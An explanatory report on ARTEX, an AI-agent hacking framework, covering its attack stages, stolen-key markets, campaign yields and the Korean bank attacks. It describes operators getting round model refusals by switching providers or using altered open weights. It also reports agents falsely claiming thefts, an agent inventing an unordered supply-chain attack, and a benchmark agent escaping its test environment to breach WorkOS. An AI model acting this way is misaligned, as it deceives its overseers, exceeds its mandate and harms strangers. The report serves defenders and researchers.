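Google's researchers describe ARTEX as a platform for command and control, which means directing operations on machines an intruder has already reached. Microsoft focuses on the agents' roles, which cover how they choose their work before and after the intruder reaches a machine. The two descriptions are compatible, and Infosecurity Magazine's account of Microsoft's report also uses the phrase "command-and-control."

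### Which stages ARTEX automates

Microsoft and Google have each published a more detailed list of stages than the FBI's "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration". Microsoft lists eight kinds of behaviour it had observed by November, and Google lists the stages across which ARTEX and similar frameworks manage their agents.

| Stage | Microsoft, as reported by @IT | Google, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine |
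|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Surveys of networks and web applications | Reconnaissance and scanning |
| First access | Attacks on web applications and on passwords | Initial access |
| Keeping access | Programs left on web servers | Persistence |
| Gaining privileges | Powerful roles assigned to accounts in cloud services | Privilege escalation |
| Moving through the network | Lateral movement | Internal reconnaissance and lateral movement |
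| Reaching the goal | Collection of passwords, keys and database contents | "Completion of objectives" |

The two lists agree closely but rest on different kinds of evidence. Microsoft's list comes from watching attacks, so each item has happened at least once. Google's describes a group of frameworks together, so an item could be there because of PentAGI or Cairn rather than ARTEX. "Completion of objectives" is also vague and could mean copying data, locking files for ransom or reaching the system that the operator named.

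Published descriptions of ARTEX's parts are most detailed for the early stages of an intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine says the framework comes with tools for surveying networks, mapping and attacking web applications, and placing a program on a web server. It gives password attacks as an example of what operators add themselves. Without additions, ARTEX is therefore probably best at finding and entering websites, and its performance in later stages may depend more on what the operator adds. That may also be why Cisco Talos and Microsoft differed over whether ARTEX was already capable of lateral movement.

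None of these stages required a new technique. Microsoft, quoted by Help Net Security, says that ARTEX relies on "common, pre-existing penetration testing tools and techniques". These include trying weak passwords, exploiting flaws in websites and reading keys left in configuration files, all of which human attackers did long before 2026. Google also found that ARTEX and similar frameworks had not changed the mechanics of the intrusions.

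Microsoft's finding is about methods, and the code that carries them out can still be new. When a language model writes attack code for a single use, no security company will have seen that exact file, even if the method is twenty years old. Defenders have a better chance of catching it if they look for suspicious behaviour, such as a web server suddenly reading a list of passwords, than if they look for known files.

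## Which language models run ARTEX, and do their safeguards stop misuse?

The quality of the code ARTEX's agents write and of the decisions its planner makes depends on the language model the operator has connected. In the few installations that researchers have examined from the inside, operators mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family. Safeguards on an American model hindered one operator, who switched models in response.

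### What "any model" includes

An ARTEX operator can use Claude, GPT or DeepSeek on the provider's servers, with an API key that identifies the account to charge. Every request then passes through those servers, so the provider can log it, train its model to refuse such requests, or close the account.

Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) points out that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a rented server, where no provider checks requests, keeps logs or bans accounts. The article reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and saw mentions of open-weight models rise sharply.

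A downloaded model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to. But people who have the weights can alter them to remove this behaviour, and Bitsight found forum members doing so. According to @IT, Microsoft says ARTEX can use such altered models.

DeepSeek offers its models through a paid online service and as downloadable weights. The company can observe operators who use the service but not those who download the weights. Finding a DeepSeek model in an ARTEX installation therefore does not show whether any provider could have intervened.

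Microsoft warns that no single provider can control ARTEX or see all its activity, because ARTEX can use models from different companies. If one model refuses a request, the job can continue with another company's model. An installation can also spread its requests across several companies. @IT reports that ARTEX switches automatically to another provider or key when an account reaches its usage limit, so a campaign can move between companies even if none of them has objected to it.

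A provider that handles only a tenth of a campaign's requests could still learn much more than a tenth of what the campaign is doing. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the framework has to send the relevant background every time, including instructions and earlier results.

### Which models operators chose

The best evidence comes from ten installations whose operators had left their entire databases open to the internet. Check Point's researchers could see which models each operator had set up and what the agents had done with them. DeepSeek's Flash models appeared most often, according to IT-Online, and three of the ten had American models configured.

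The researchers saw safeguards take effect only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, after which the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models. The safeguards kept this operator from using a strong model but did not stop the work. This does not show that every other American model complied with attack requests, since an operator can configure a model and then hardly use it, leaving it few chances to refuse.

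In its alert of 13 November, the FBI gave three reasons for the preference for DeepSeek Flash: the models are capable, they cost relatively little, and they show a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing", as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. This is probably not an independent finding. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* notes that the alert only summarises 11 earlier reports, and the FBI's reference to "attacker-controlled ARTEX instances" closely matches Check Point's study.

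Ten installations are a small sample, and an unusual one because their operators carelessly left their databases exposed. A state group with better security and a larger budget might choose different models. But the attacker in the Korean bank cases made a similar choice, mainly using a DeepSeek Flash model while also running Claude Code and Grok, according to TechRadar. The FBI's alert lists Grok with DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi as "open-source or Chinese-origin", although Grok is American.

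Price matters because agents process so much text. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and one operation in Check Point's databases processed about 36 billion tokens. Check Point estimated that this would cost $700 to $1,500 at DeepSeek's official prices, or roughly two to four cents per million tokens. Google found underground sellers charging $0.10 to $25 per million tokens for access to leading models and to models stripped of their restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. At the lowest of those prices, the same operation would have cost $3,600.

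The comparison is rough because providers often discount text that a model has recently processed, and agents resend a lot of it. But it suggests that an operator satisfied with DeepSeek Flash can buy legitimate access for less than the price of stolen access to a better model. A cheap model is often good enough to exploit the default passwords and misconfigured systems that these frameworks mostly target.

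### Why a provider can't easily tell a test from an attack

A model cannot check whether a system's owner has agreed to a test, because the agreement is in a contract or an email. The model receives an instruction, some output from a security tool and perhaps a website's address, which can all be the same whether or not the owner agreed.

In the furniture maker's test, a worker logged in as one invented customer and requested another's order. A thief with two accounts at the shop would make the same request. Misuse is even harder to detect in ARTEX because each worker gets only a short instruction for one piece of the job. Checking whether a page requires a password is ordinary maintenance, and that task alone may not show how the planner will use the answer.

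If providers refused all such work, they would also turn away defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, was dealing with an intrusion, the leading American models misclassified its defensive requests as offensive and refused them. TechRadar reports that the company instead defended itself with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own servers. Stricter refusals would cause more cases like this, and attackers could switch to the same Chinese model.

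Providers can get better evidence by looking at more than a single conversation. An account whose agents probe hundreds of unrelated organisations in a dozen countries is unlikely to belong to a tester with one client. A large testing firm might show a similar pattern, but it could identify itself and show its contracts. These checks require the provider to know its customer, and they fail if the attacker uses someone else's account.

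### What Amazon's decoys recorded

Amazon published a study of ARTEX campaigns on 13 November, the day of the FBI's alert. It drew on MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy systems that attract attackers so researchers can watch them. Some decoys imitated popular language-model services, and ARTEX agents sent them requests between 3 October and 5 November.

Black Engineer explains that these requests carried the agents' campaign records. The agents treated the decoys as real models, so they sent the background a model needs to choose the next step. Amazon's researchers could therefore read the operators' instructions and the agents' plans and reported results.

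The most prominent campaign stole access to AI models. Its agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, took the API keys stored in them, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. Amazon called the campaign "a self-sustaining operation in which stolen keys paid for the LLM inference" behind further thefts, as quoted by The Vanguard USA. (LLM inference is the computing a language model does to answer a request.)

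The records listed hundreds of targets. Many were gateways, programs that let a company's software use models from several providers through one connection. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* explains that the attackers favoured gateways because one gateway can hold keys for many accounts.

The campaign was "self-sustaining" in how it paid for its models, but people still directed it. According to Cybernews, operators told the agents which countries to target and in what order, to prioritize businesses' live systems over personal projects, and to grade each stolen credential by what it could access. Sample instructions also excluded government domains and targets in mainland China.

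Another campaign targeted cryptocurrency exchanges, which have to verify customers' identities and often ask for live video of the person's face. The attackers tried to get past these checks with real-time deepfakes, AI-generated video that imitates a real person.

Amazon could not verify every outcome that the agents claimed, and it warned that attackers had not necessarily broken into every target in the records. This caution is justified, because agents in the cryptocurrency campaign Check Point studied had reported thefts that never happened. But Amazon could see what operators had asked for, because the requests contained their instructions. Amazon told customers who might have been affected and published its findings so that other organisations could investigate.

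The study can't show how common key theft is among ARTEX operators. A decoy that imitates an AI service will mainly attract people who want to use one for free, so a group that pays DeepSeek or runs its own model would probably never appear in these records. The dates are those of Amazon's recordings. Cybernews treats them as the beginning and end of the campaign, but the thefts may have started earlier or continued elsewhere.

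Amazon had moderate confidence that separate groups linked to China were responsible. Columbus Post applies that confidence level to the use of ARTEX too, while the other accounts report its use as fact.

### The trade in stolen AI access

Criminals were stealing AI access before ARTEX existed. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that Pillar Security found between December 2025 and January 2026. One part of the operation searched for exposed AI services, another tested them, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%.

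The trade has since grown. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, puts the largest discounts at 97%. Google's researchers described a reseller called Jet Night that offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a comparable legitimate subscription. They concluded that it could profit only by using stolen keys.

The owners of stolen keys pay for the thieves' usage. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that a thief supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, costing the owner of the keys nearly a million dollars. Another attacker used a key stolen from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for about three weeks. METR valued the usage at about $600,000, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at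 unprecedented scale*.

A stolen key lets an ARTEX operator use the models at someone else's expense and helps conceal who is using them. The provider's records show the activity under the account of the company that lost the key, which may have been a customer in good standing for years.

Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). Attempts against all other technologies rose by 80% over the same period. ARTEX may have contributed, but it came out only in late July, and attackers have plenty of other software for such attacks. Clubic says the attackers mainly want cloud credentials and the chance to run their own AI at the victims' expense.

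### What providers can still do

Closing accounts works best against people who depend on one service. Occupational Health & Safety's *Microsoft, OpenAI Shut Down State-Sponsored Hackers Using OpenAI LLMs* (2024) reported that in February 2024 OpenAI disabled the accounts of several state-sponsored hacking groups it had investigated with Microsoft. The two companies had found no significant attacks using the models. An ARTEX operator who loses an account can connect another provider's model, and LB.ua reports that some sellers of stolen access promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account.

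Watching for stolen keys is more promising, because the provider does not have to decide whether the work is a test or an attack. It can block any requests the key's owner did not make, regardless of their content. Large-scale theft is also easy to spot, because a company's usage might jump from a few thousand requests a day to half a million in a morning. Even if nobody noticed, a spending limit on the account would contain the damage.

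This already disrupts the trade to some extent. Jet Night has announced several outages, and Google says this is probably because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. But the speed of detection varies widely. In one case Google described, criminals made millions of requests in the 24 hours or so before anyone revoked the credentials, while METR's attacker had three weeks.

Refusals are still useful when a job needs a better model than the attacker can get elsewhere. They matter less for simple jobs, which a cheap or downloaded model can do. Their value therefore depends on how far the best restricted models are ahead of the best unrestricted ones, and it falls whenever a developer releases a stronger open-weight model.

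DeepSeek may be able to do more to stop misuse than any American provider, if operators are using its online service. It could look for ARTEX's characteristic requests across many accounts and close those that are plainly attacking strangers. However, operators could then download the weights and run the model themselves. This would take more effort and computing power, but DeepSeek could no longer see their requests, and it cannot recall weights it has published. The company renting out the server could still shut it down, but would usually need a victim's complaint to learn of the misuse.

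## How much does ARTEX do without a human, and how often does it succeed?

In the campaigns that researchers have followed from the inside, a person chose the goal and ARTEX's agents did almost all the technical work. The agents broke into real systems, usually through simple flaws. But most of what they took was useless to the operator, and one campaign earned nothing. Nobody has published an overall success rate, so the best evidence is a few cases in which researchers could compare what the agents sought with what they got.

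### What ten exposed databases can show

Most of these cases come from *Hacking on Autopilot* (Check Point Research, 5 November 2026). The ten open databases that revealed operators' choice of models also contained their instructions and the agents' messages, so the researchers could separate what a person had asked for from what the agents had decided. A victim's logs rarely allow this, because they may record forty password attempts in a minute but not whether somebody told the software to make them.

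The operators typed very little. According to IT-Online, they usually set a goal and left the agents to pursue it, returning to ask about progress or whether a target had been compromised, and occasionally to change priorities. One operator typically asked, "Which one is closest to the goal?"

Ten installations are about 0.6% of the live consoles Check Point counted, and people careless enough to expose their databases may also choose poor targets or fail to check the agents' work. A more skilled operator might get better results from the same software, but might also intervene more, as the person behind Vapor Panda's campaign did at key decisions. The hands-off style Check Point saw may therefore reflect these operators' habits as much as the software's abilities.

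They were also mostly after money. Their targets included cryptocurrency services, gambling sites and payment companies, and some wanted to take gambling websites offline. A thief who can't break into one website can try another, but a spy who wants a particular ministry's email can't switch targets. These databases are therefore a poor guide to how ARTEX would perform against a single well-defended organisation.

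A single clear case is enough to prove that agents can work for days with almost no direction and get into strangers' systems. Estimating how often that happens requires a larger and less selective sample than the published cases, particularly since researchers tend to write up the eventful campaigns.

### Three campaigns and their yields

One operator wanted certificates for signing iPhone apps. An iPhone normally runs only apps that are digitally signed with a certificate from Apple. Grey-market signing services use these certificates to let customers install apps from outside Apple's store, so a stolen certificate can be worth reselling.

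The operator ran two ARTEX consoles in parallel against ten of these services, from 14 to 29 October according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). The agents searched the systems they had broken into for certificate databases and took more than 300 certificates with their passwords. Three certificates passed the agents' checks that the password and private key worked, that the certificate had not expired, that Apple had not revoked it, and that it came with the profile an iPhone needs to accept it.

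The yield was about 1%. This was the 36-billion-token operation that Check Point priced at $700 to $1,500, so each usable certificate cost roughly $230 to $500 in model use. Whether the operator profited also depends on the resale price, server costs and the value of the operator's time.

The agents reached the databases and correctly rejected most of the contents, so the low yield reflects the quality of the certificates more than the agents' ability to break in. Apple can revoke a certificate when it discovers misuse, and services of this kind presumably accumulate many unusable ones.

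The second campaign targeted 13 sites that deal in accounts for Chinese mobile games. In about five days, the agents collected more than 190,000 sets of login data for *Honor of Kings*. About 3.3% of a tested sample still gave access to an account, so Check Point estimated that around 6,000 in total worked.

If the tests behind that estimate covered 1,000 records chosen at random, the usual margin of error would allow for about 4,000 to 8,000 working records, and a smaller sample would widen the range. Even 4,000 would be more usable items than either of the other two campaigns produced. This campaign may also have needed the least skill, because some of the sites kept sensitive data in ordinary files that anyone could reach over the internet. One of those files held 21.5 megabytes of information for taking over accounts.

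The third operator told the agents to steal cryptocurrency from hundreds of services that handle payments. They worked for four days and generated 400,791 messages, about 70 a minute. They got into databases and found serious weaknesses, including some that let an intruder run commands on a server, but the operator's wallet remained empty.

| Campaign | Time | What the agents obtained | What the operator could use | Yield |
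|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing certificates | About two weeks | More than 300 certificates | 3 certificates | About 1% |
| Game accounts | About five days | More than 190,000 login records | About 6,000 records (estimate) | About 3.3% |
| Cryptocurrency | Four days | 230 findings from 292 objectives | $0 | None |

A finding is an agent's own report of a security weakness. It can describe anything from an outdated program to complete control of a server, and it may be wrong or repeat another agent's report. The cryptocurrency campaign looks much better by this measure, with nearly 58 findings a day, or about four for every five objectives.

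Findings are what the client pays for in an authorised test, but they are also the wrong measure of success for a thief, who needs a complete route from the weakness to the money. An agent that gets into a payment company's customer database has a serious finding, but it can't move any funds if the company keeps its withdrawal keys elsewhere.

These yields don't measure the harm to victims. After an intruder copies a company's database, the company must investigate the break-in, replace its passwords and perhaps notify its customers, even if the intruder can't sell any of the records.

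### The thefts that never happened

In several cases, the agents in the cryptocurrency campaign told their operator that they had withdrawn the money. They had sent a request to a payment service's API and treated a reply marked "success" as proof of the theft. Spider's Web reports that the transaction history showed no incoming payments.

A reply of this kind often means only that the server received the request and could process it. The service might still hold a withdrawal for approval, or reject it later because the account is empty. Confirming that the money moved requires checking the account balance.

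Cryptocurrency transfers are easy to check because most currencies record them in a public ledger. The agents that made the false reports either did not check the ledger or did not change their conclusion after checking it. But the agents in the certificate campaign ran a series of checks on what they had collected and rejected about 99% of it. This suggests that ARTEX's agents can verify their work, at least when success has a clear technical definition. They seem less reliable when success depends on a later event on a system they are not looking at.

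False reports also reduce the labour that the agents save. An operator who has set hundreds of objectives must either spend time checking the agents' claims or risk acting on a theft that did not occur.

Defenders have a similar problem with exploits written by AI. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, released patches for two flaws. Hundreds of non-working demonstrations of the flaws then appeared online, and Help Net Security reports that security staff had to check each one.

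### A supply-chain attack nobody had ordered

The most striking example in Check Point's study of agents acting on their own comes from the campaign that earned nothing. After the first attempts brought in no money, the operator let the agents look for more victims themselves. While examining the systems behind a particular cryptocurrency wallet, one agent found an API that required no login and exposed keys to an Amazon cloud storage area.

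The storage area held iPhone apps and web pages that a cryptocurrency service distributed to its users, and anyone with the keys could change the files. The agent identified this as a way to reach the service's users, made an unauthorised change, and checked that it had worked. This is a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches people through a supplier they trust. The owners later restored the original files, and the researchers found no evidence that the operator profited.

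The operator wanted money, had left the method open, and had widened the search to new victims. The agent chose to tamper with software that strangers install on their phones as a way to pursue that goal. The operator had never told it to do this. Someone who sets a broad goal can therefore become responsible for a kind of attack they had not considered, against people they did not know were involved.

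Agents capable of this still could not tell whether they had been paid. A withdrawal is harder for an agent to check than a change to a file. It can reread a file after changing it, but when it asks a payment service for a withdrawal, it sees only the service's reply and has to check elsewhere whether the money arrived.

### What was left for people to do

IT-Online reports that the 292 cryptocurrency objectives needed no further prompting after the operator had set them. That seems to describe the first part of the campaign, because after that part failed, the operator stepped in to let the agents search more widely. This small intervention changed who could become a victim. In the certificate campaign, the operator's questions about progress may also have influenced the agents, since asking which target is closest to the goal can encourage them to concentrate on it.

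The people in these campaigns therefore no longer made the technical decisions, but they still chose what to steal and from what kind of business, paid for the models, and decided whether to continue. After the Vapor Panda campaign became public, Google threat researcher Rohit Nambiar said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews.

Google's report of 16 November describes a different framework, exploit_agent, that comes closer than ARTEX to working without a human. Google's researchers found it on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims. exploit_agent compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update to find the flaw that the update repairs, then writes and runs an exploit without waiting for a person. Google called this the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of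 flaws with no human in the loop.

Both statements can be correct, because they cover different portions of an attack. Nobody had to approve the steps between the update and the exploit. But a person had built the system and supplied it with models, and the victims' data suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education sites. A comment in one of the system's files called the work a "pilot".

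Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of that report, or between mid-February and mid-May 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Check Point's evidence supports the prediction of autonomy more strongly than the prediction of sophistication. The agents it describes already needed little direction, but they mostly relied on weak passwords, missing logins and similar mistakes by the victims.

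### How fast the agents work

In their findings of 30 October, Google's incident responders describe an ARTEX campaign against companies in the United States and Europe, including makers of business software and semiconductors. The attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case, according to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* (2026).

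The four-hour figure is a better guide to what a victim in that campaign could expect than the 15-minute figure, which many articles about ARTEX lead with. Both figures come from the same campaign and may partly reflect the skill of the people running it. Neither includes the time it took to obtain the first account.

Microsoft measured a longer stretch of the attack, from initial targeting to privileged cloud access, and found that one group completed it in under three hours in several cases. This is consistent with Google's typical four hours, because Microsoft was describing only some of the intrusions. The two companies were also looking at overlapping activity, so their figures aren't independent. The FBI's alert, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), also gives a time of "under three hours" for some intrusions. Since the alert summarises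 earlier reports, this is probably Microsoft's number again.

In a different kind of attack, Microsoft saw an agent take even less time, going from searching GitHub for leaked keys to stealing data in five minutes, Help Net Security reports. The agent had no defences to get through because a programmer had already published a working key.

ARTEX can perform individual actions faster than any person could. While checking an account's permissions in Amazon's cloud, it generated 27 logged events in 23 seconds. In Microsoft's cloud, it wrote a test file to a storage area and deleted it in less than half a second. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike estimated that an attacker at a keyboard issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500 (one every 2.4 seconds).

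This does not make an intrusion nearly 40 times as fast. At 27 events in 23 seconds, an agent would generate about 17,000 events in four hours, and no intrusion should need that many to reach one administrator's account. Either the bursts are short, with long waits for the language model or the operator in between, or many of the actions lead nowhere. Google found signs of wasted actions in the intrusion where several agents seemed to have overwritten each other's work. Actions that undid another agent's progress would still count towards the hourly total.

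The agents also acted conspicuously. In one network, they listed more than 110,000 entries in Active Directory, the directory of accounts and computers that many organisations use to control access. In another case, ARTEX used a business application's notification feature to send a test message to more than 1,300 employees. Google says these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and considers their current use unsophisticated but effective.

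Ordinary defences stopped some attempts. @IT reports that agents could not complete some cloud operations because the stolen account lacked permission, and that security software on individual computers stopped some agents from moving through a network. An agent can rewrite a failed script in seconds, but the new script will also fail if the account still lacks the necessary permission.

Google's cases can't show how often such defences work. Companies call in incident responders when they suspect a serious break-in. If a missing permission ends an attack in its first minute, the victim may never notice or hire anyone to investigate. Failed attacks are therefore probably much more common than Google's findings suggest. Check Point's databases include attempts that no victim reported, so they avoid this bias, but they come from weaker operators.

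### What an attempt costs

The costs of the campaigns in Check Point's study seem to have varied widely, although Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) says they ran for "just a few hundred dollars". The certificate campaign cost at least $700. The cryptocurrency campaign processed 167.5 million tokens, less than 1/200 as many as the certificate campaign, which would cost about $3 to $7 at the same average price per token.

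That second figure looks too low. It works out to about 420 tokens per message, but agents normally resend a lot of background with every request, so the count may leave out part of the text. Even if the real cost were twenty times higher, four days of attacks on hundreds of services would have cost less than $150 in model use.

Getting deep into one organisation takes more tokens. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's planning agents used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens during a single intrusion by Vapor Panda. At the certificate campaign's price per token, that would cost between $27 and $58, not counting the worker agents or the text the models wrote.

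These prices help explain why operators tolerate such low yields. An ARTEX operator can fail at most attempts and still profit if the occasional success is worth more than the total cost of using the model. The cryptocurrency campaign earned nothing, so it could not make a profit even at these low prices.

### A benchmark run that reached a real company

In October, an ARTEX agent also broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a login provider. The researcher running the agent says WorkOS was never a target. He or she was running benchmark evaluations, which measure how well an agent performs on set hacking tasks, and the agent left its test environment.

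WorkOS dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. According to menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS*, the agent retrieved data in bulk on 30 October, and the company discovered the intrusion the same day. The data included business contacts, account histories and summaries of conversations with customers, which could make a fraudulent email more convincing.

The agent did not need to do anything difficult. WorkOS found that it had left the application's API open to the internet, protected by a predictable development credential that should not have been live. It had not limited how many requests a user could make, and its monitoring alerted it too late. Check Point's agents exploited similar mistakes on purpose.

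An outside forensic firm compared the researcher's records with WorkOS's logs and found that the times and requests matched. This is good evidence that the researcher's agent was responsible for the contact, but weaker evidence that the researcher didn't intend it, because the logs would look the same either way. The researcher did cooperate with the company, though, and WorkOS describes the contact as unintended.

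If that is right, ARTEX can harm a stranger even when its operator has named no real target. Unlike the agent in the supply-chain case, which found an unexpected way to pursue a criminal's goal, the agent in the WorkOS incident had a harmless goal but pursued it against the wrong system. An agent told to break into things may not be able to tell a practice target from a badly protected sales application.

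One incident can't show how often this happens. If an agent strays onto somebody else's system for a few minutes and takes nothing, neither side may notice. WorkOS took five days to discover an agent that went on to copy its customer data. The researcher says they have deleted that data and did not share it, but WorkOS's customers can't verify this.

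## Which attacks have been tied to ARTEX, and on what evidence?

The researcher in the WorkOS case shared records of what the agent had done. Criminals rarely do, so investigators usually rely on what the attacker left behind. They have the best evidence for the attacks on South Korean financial firms, because that attacker kept working files on servers anyone could open. The public evidence is much weaker for two of the best-known cases, at the European Commission and at three American intelligence agencies. In both, the link to ARTEX comes mainly from anonymous officials.

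### How investigators recognise ARTEX

The attacker's own files are the strongest evidence. A configuration file shows how the operator set up ARTEX, and a session history shows what the operator asked an AI model to do and how it responded. If the entries name a victim and their times match the victim's logs, there is little doubt that ARTEX was used in the attack. Amazon's decoys captured similar campaign records, but Amazon had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*.

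An exposed console is weaker evidence. An ARTEX console on a server that took part in an attack shows that somebody installed ARTEX there. But attackers often keep several tools on one machine, and the console alone does not show which one they used in the attack.

Network traffic is even less reliable evidence. Microsoft found that ARTEX's traffic sometimes has features typical of its built-in testing tools, but that attackers can and do change the details that simple filters check. Those tools are also available outside ARTEX, so a match may come from someone running one by hand.

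Behaviour is harder to disguise. Help Net Security reports that ARTEX does nothing by default to hide its activity, and that its bursts of varied requests, rapid retries and sudden jumps between stages stand out in logs. This pattern helps a company notice an attack by AI agents but does little to identify the framework behind it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has described such frameworks in general in much the same terms, so PentAGI or Cairn could leave a similar pattern.

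Speed alone is the weakest evidence that an attack used ARTEX. During the attacks on the Korean banks, Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, said that human hackers would need weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on that scale. He concluded in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) that the attacker had very probably used AI. He was right, but his reasoning would apply equally to any other fast framework.

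Proof that an attacker used ARTEX would not identify the attacker, because ARTEX is public. Some hacking groups write their own programs and keep them private, so finding one is a clue to who carried out the attack. Most experts in the Korean case agreed with Park Sang-won of the Financial Security Institute that the use of ARTEX did not reveal who the attacker was, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police open formal AI bank hack probe*. Identifying the attacker requires other evidence, such as the operator's instructions, accounts or mistakes.

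### Leaked keys in public code

In the earliest known misuse of ARTEX, which Microsoft traced back to August, attackers used it to search GitHub for leaked credentials. They then used the keys they found against the organisations that owned them.

In the five-minute case, the agent searched for client secrets, which are passwords that one program uses to prove its identity to another. It used what it found to take data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft cloud service where organisations store passwords and keys. The theft may have given the attacker access to other systems, though Microsoft did not say in its published findings what the vault contained.

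Microsoft owns GitHub and runs Azure, so it was unusually well placed to see both the search and the five-minute theft. But it has not publicly named the victim, so outsiders cannot verify its account.

Black Engineer describes a slower case "at Barracuda", a security company. The attacker started with an unused cloud key and broke into about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone noticed. This account is hard to assess because it seems to come from an unnamed commentator, and it is unclear whether Barracuda was the victim or the investigator.

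### South Korea's financial firms

Shinhan Bank was the first known victim of the Korean attacks. The attacker got past an identity check in a service for loan agents around 28 September, and the breach became known two days later. South Korea's Financial Services Commission then gave other companies the IP addresses the attacker had used. According to the Russian article *Южная Корея приостановила смягчение банковской киберзащиты после атак с ИИ* (2026), these companies found break-ins at six more firms when they checked: KB Kookmin Bank, Hana Bank, BNK Busan Bank, Yegaram Savings Bank, Welcome Savings Bank and Hyundai Capital. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank found signs of attempted break-ins but no confirmed leak.

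The attacks exposed information about more than 67,000 people, including names, contact details, resident registration numbers, incomes and loan limits, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). Nearly all were customers of two firms, Yegaram (about 40,000) and Shinhan (about 25,700). Kookmin reported 119 affected customers and Hana 89. The attacker did not get control of any bank accounts, so probably stole no money directly. The regulator was more worried that criminals would use the data to make scam calls more convincing.

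The shared IP addresses suggest that one attacker or group was behind several of the break-ins, but they don't show what software the attacker used. The evidence about the software came in two stages, and the first was weak. On 2 October, security researchers reported that the Chinese title of the ARTEX console appeared on web servers linked to attacks on Korean websites, including one believed to have been involved in the Shinhan leak. Moon Jong-hyun of the Korean security company Genians thought this was reasonable grounds for suspecting AI tools. Kiến Thức's *Vụ 7 tổ chức tài chính Hàn Quốc bị tấn công*, a Vietnamese report on the finding, rightly cautioned that it did not prove AI had taken part or that the attacker was Chinese.

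CrowdStrike's report of 7 October provided much better evidence. The company started from an IP address connected with the attacks and found a server that ran ARTEX and had a publicly accessible folder. A file in the folder contained instructions in Chinese for penetration testing and a reference to a second server in Hong Kong. That server also had public folders, which held ARTEX configuration files and the histories of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

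The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that the Hong Kong machine was the attacker's main base, while the ARTEX installation on the other server was "likely responsible" for the attacks. CrowdStrike was right to say "likely", because the attacker also had other AI tools available. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* says the attacker mainly used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into particular services. The Korean regulator stressed that a hacker had used ARTEX and that it had not acted by itself.

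### The suspect in Guangdong

CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, but it did not attribute the attacks to any group it tracks. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* quotes the company's two reasons: ARTEX is Chinese, and the attacker wrote instructions in Chinese. The tool's origin is weak evidence, and the instructions are better evidence of language, although an operator could have copied them from someone else. The financial motive has firmer support in the session histories, where the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and for help finding Korean sales groups on the messaging service Telegram.

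The attacker also asked Claude to write a security researcher's résumé that presented the results of the campaign. For it, the attacker supplied details including a Telegram username, a degree from South China University of Technology and a location in Maoming, Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought these details were probably the attacker's own but said it could not definitively link them to the attacker.

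The attacker's personal details are also inconsistent. The attacker first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, and later gave an age of 26, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). At least one of these is false, so the rest of the résumé may be too. Reuters called the phone number in CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

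The Telegram username is a more useful clue than the biography because it also appeared in sessions about weaknesses in an online marketplace for digital gifts, and in activity against what may be a Chinese payment platform. This suggests that one person, or at least one account, was behind several money-making schemes. The pattern also fits a criminal better than a Chinese government hacker, who would have little reason to attack a payment company at home.

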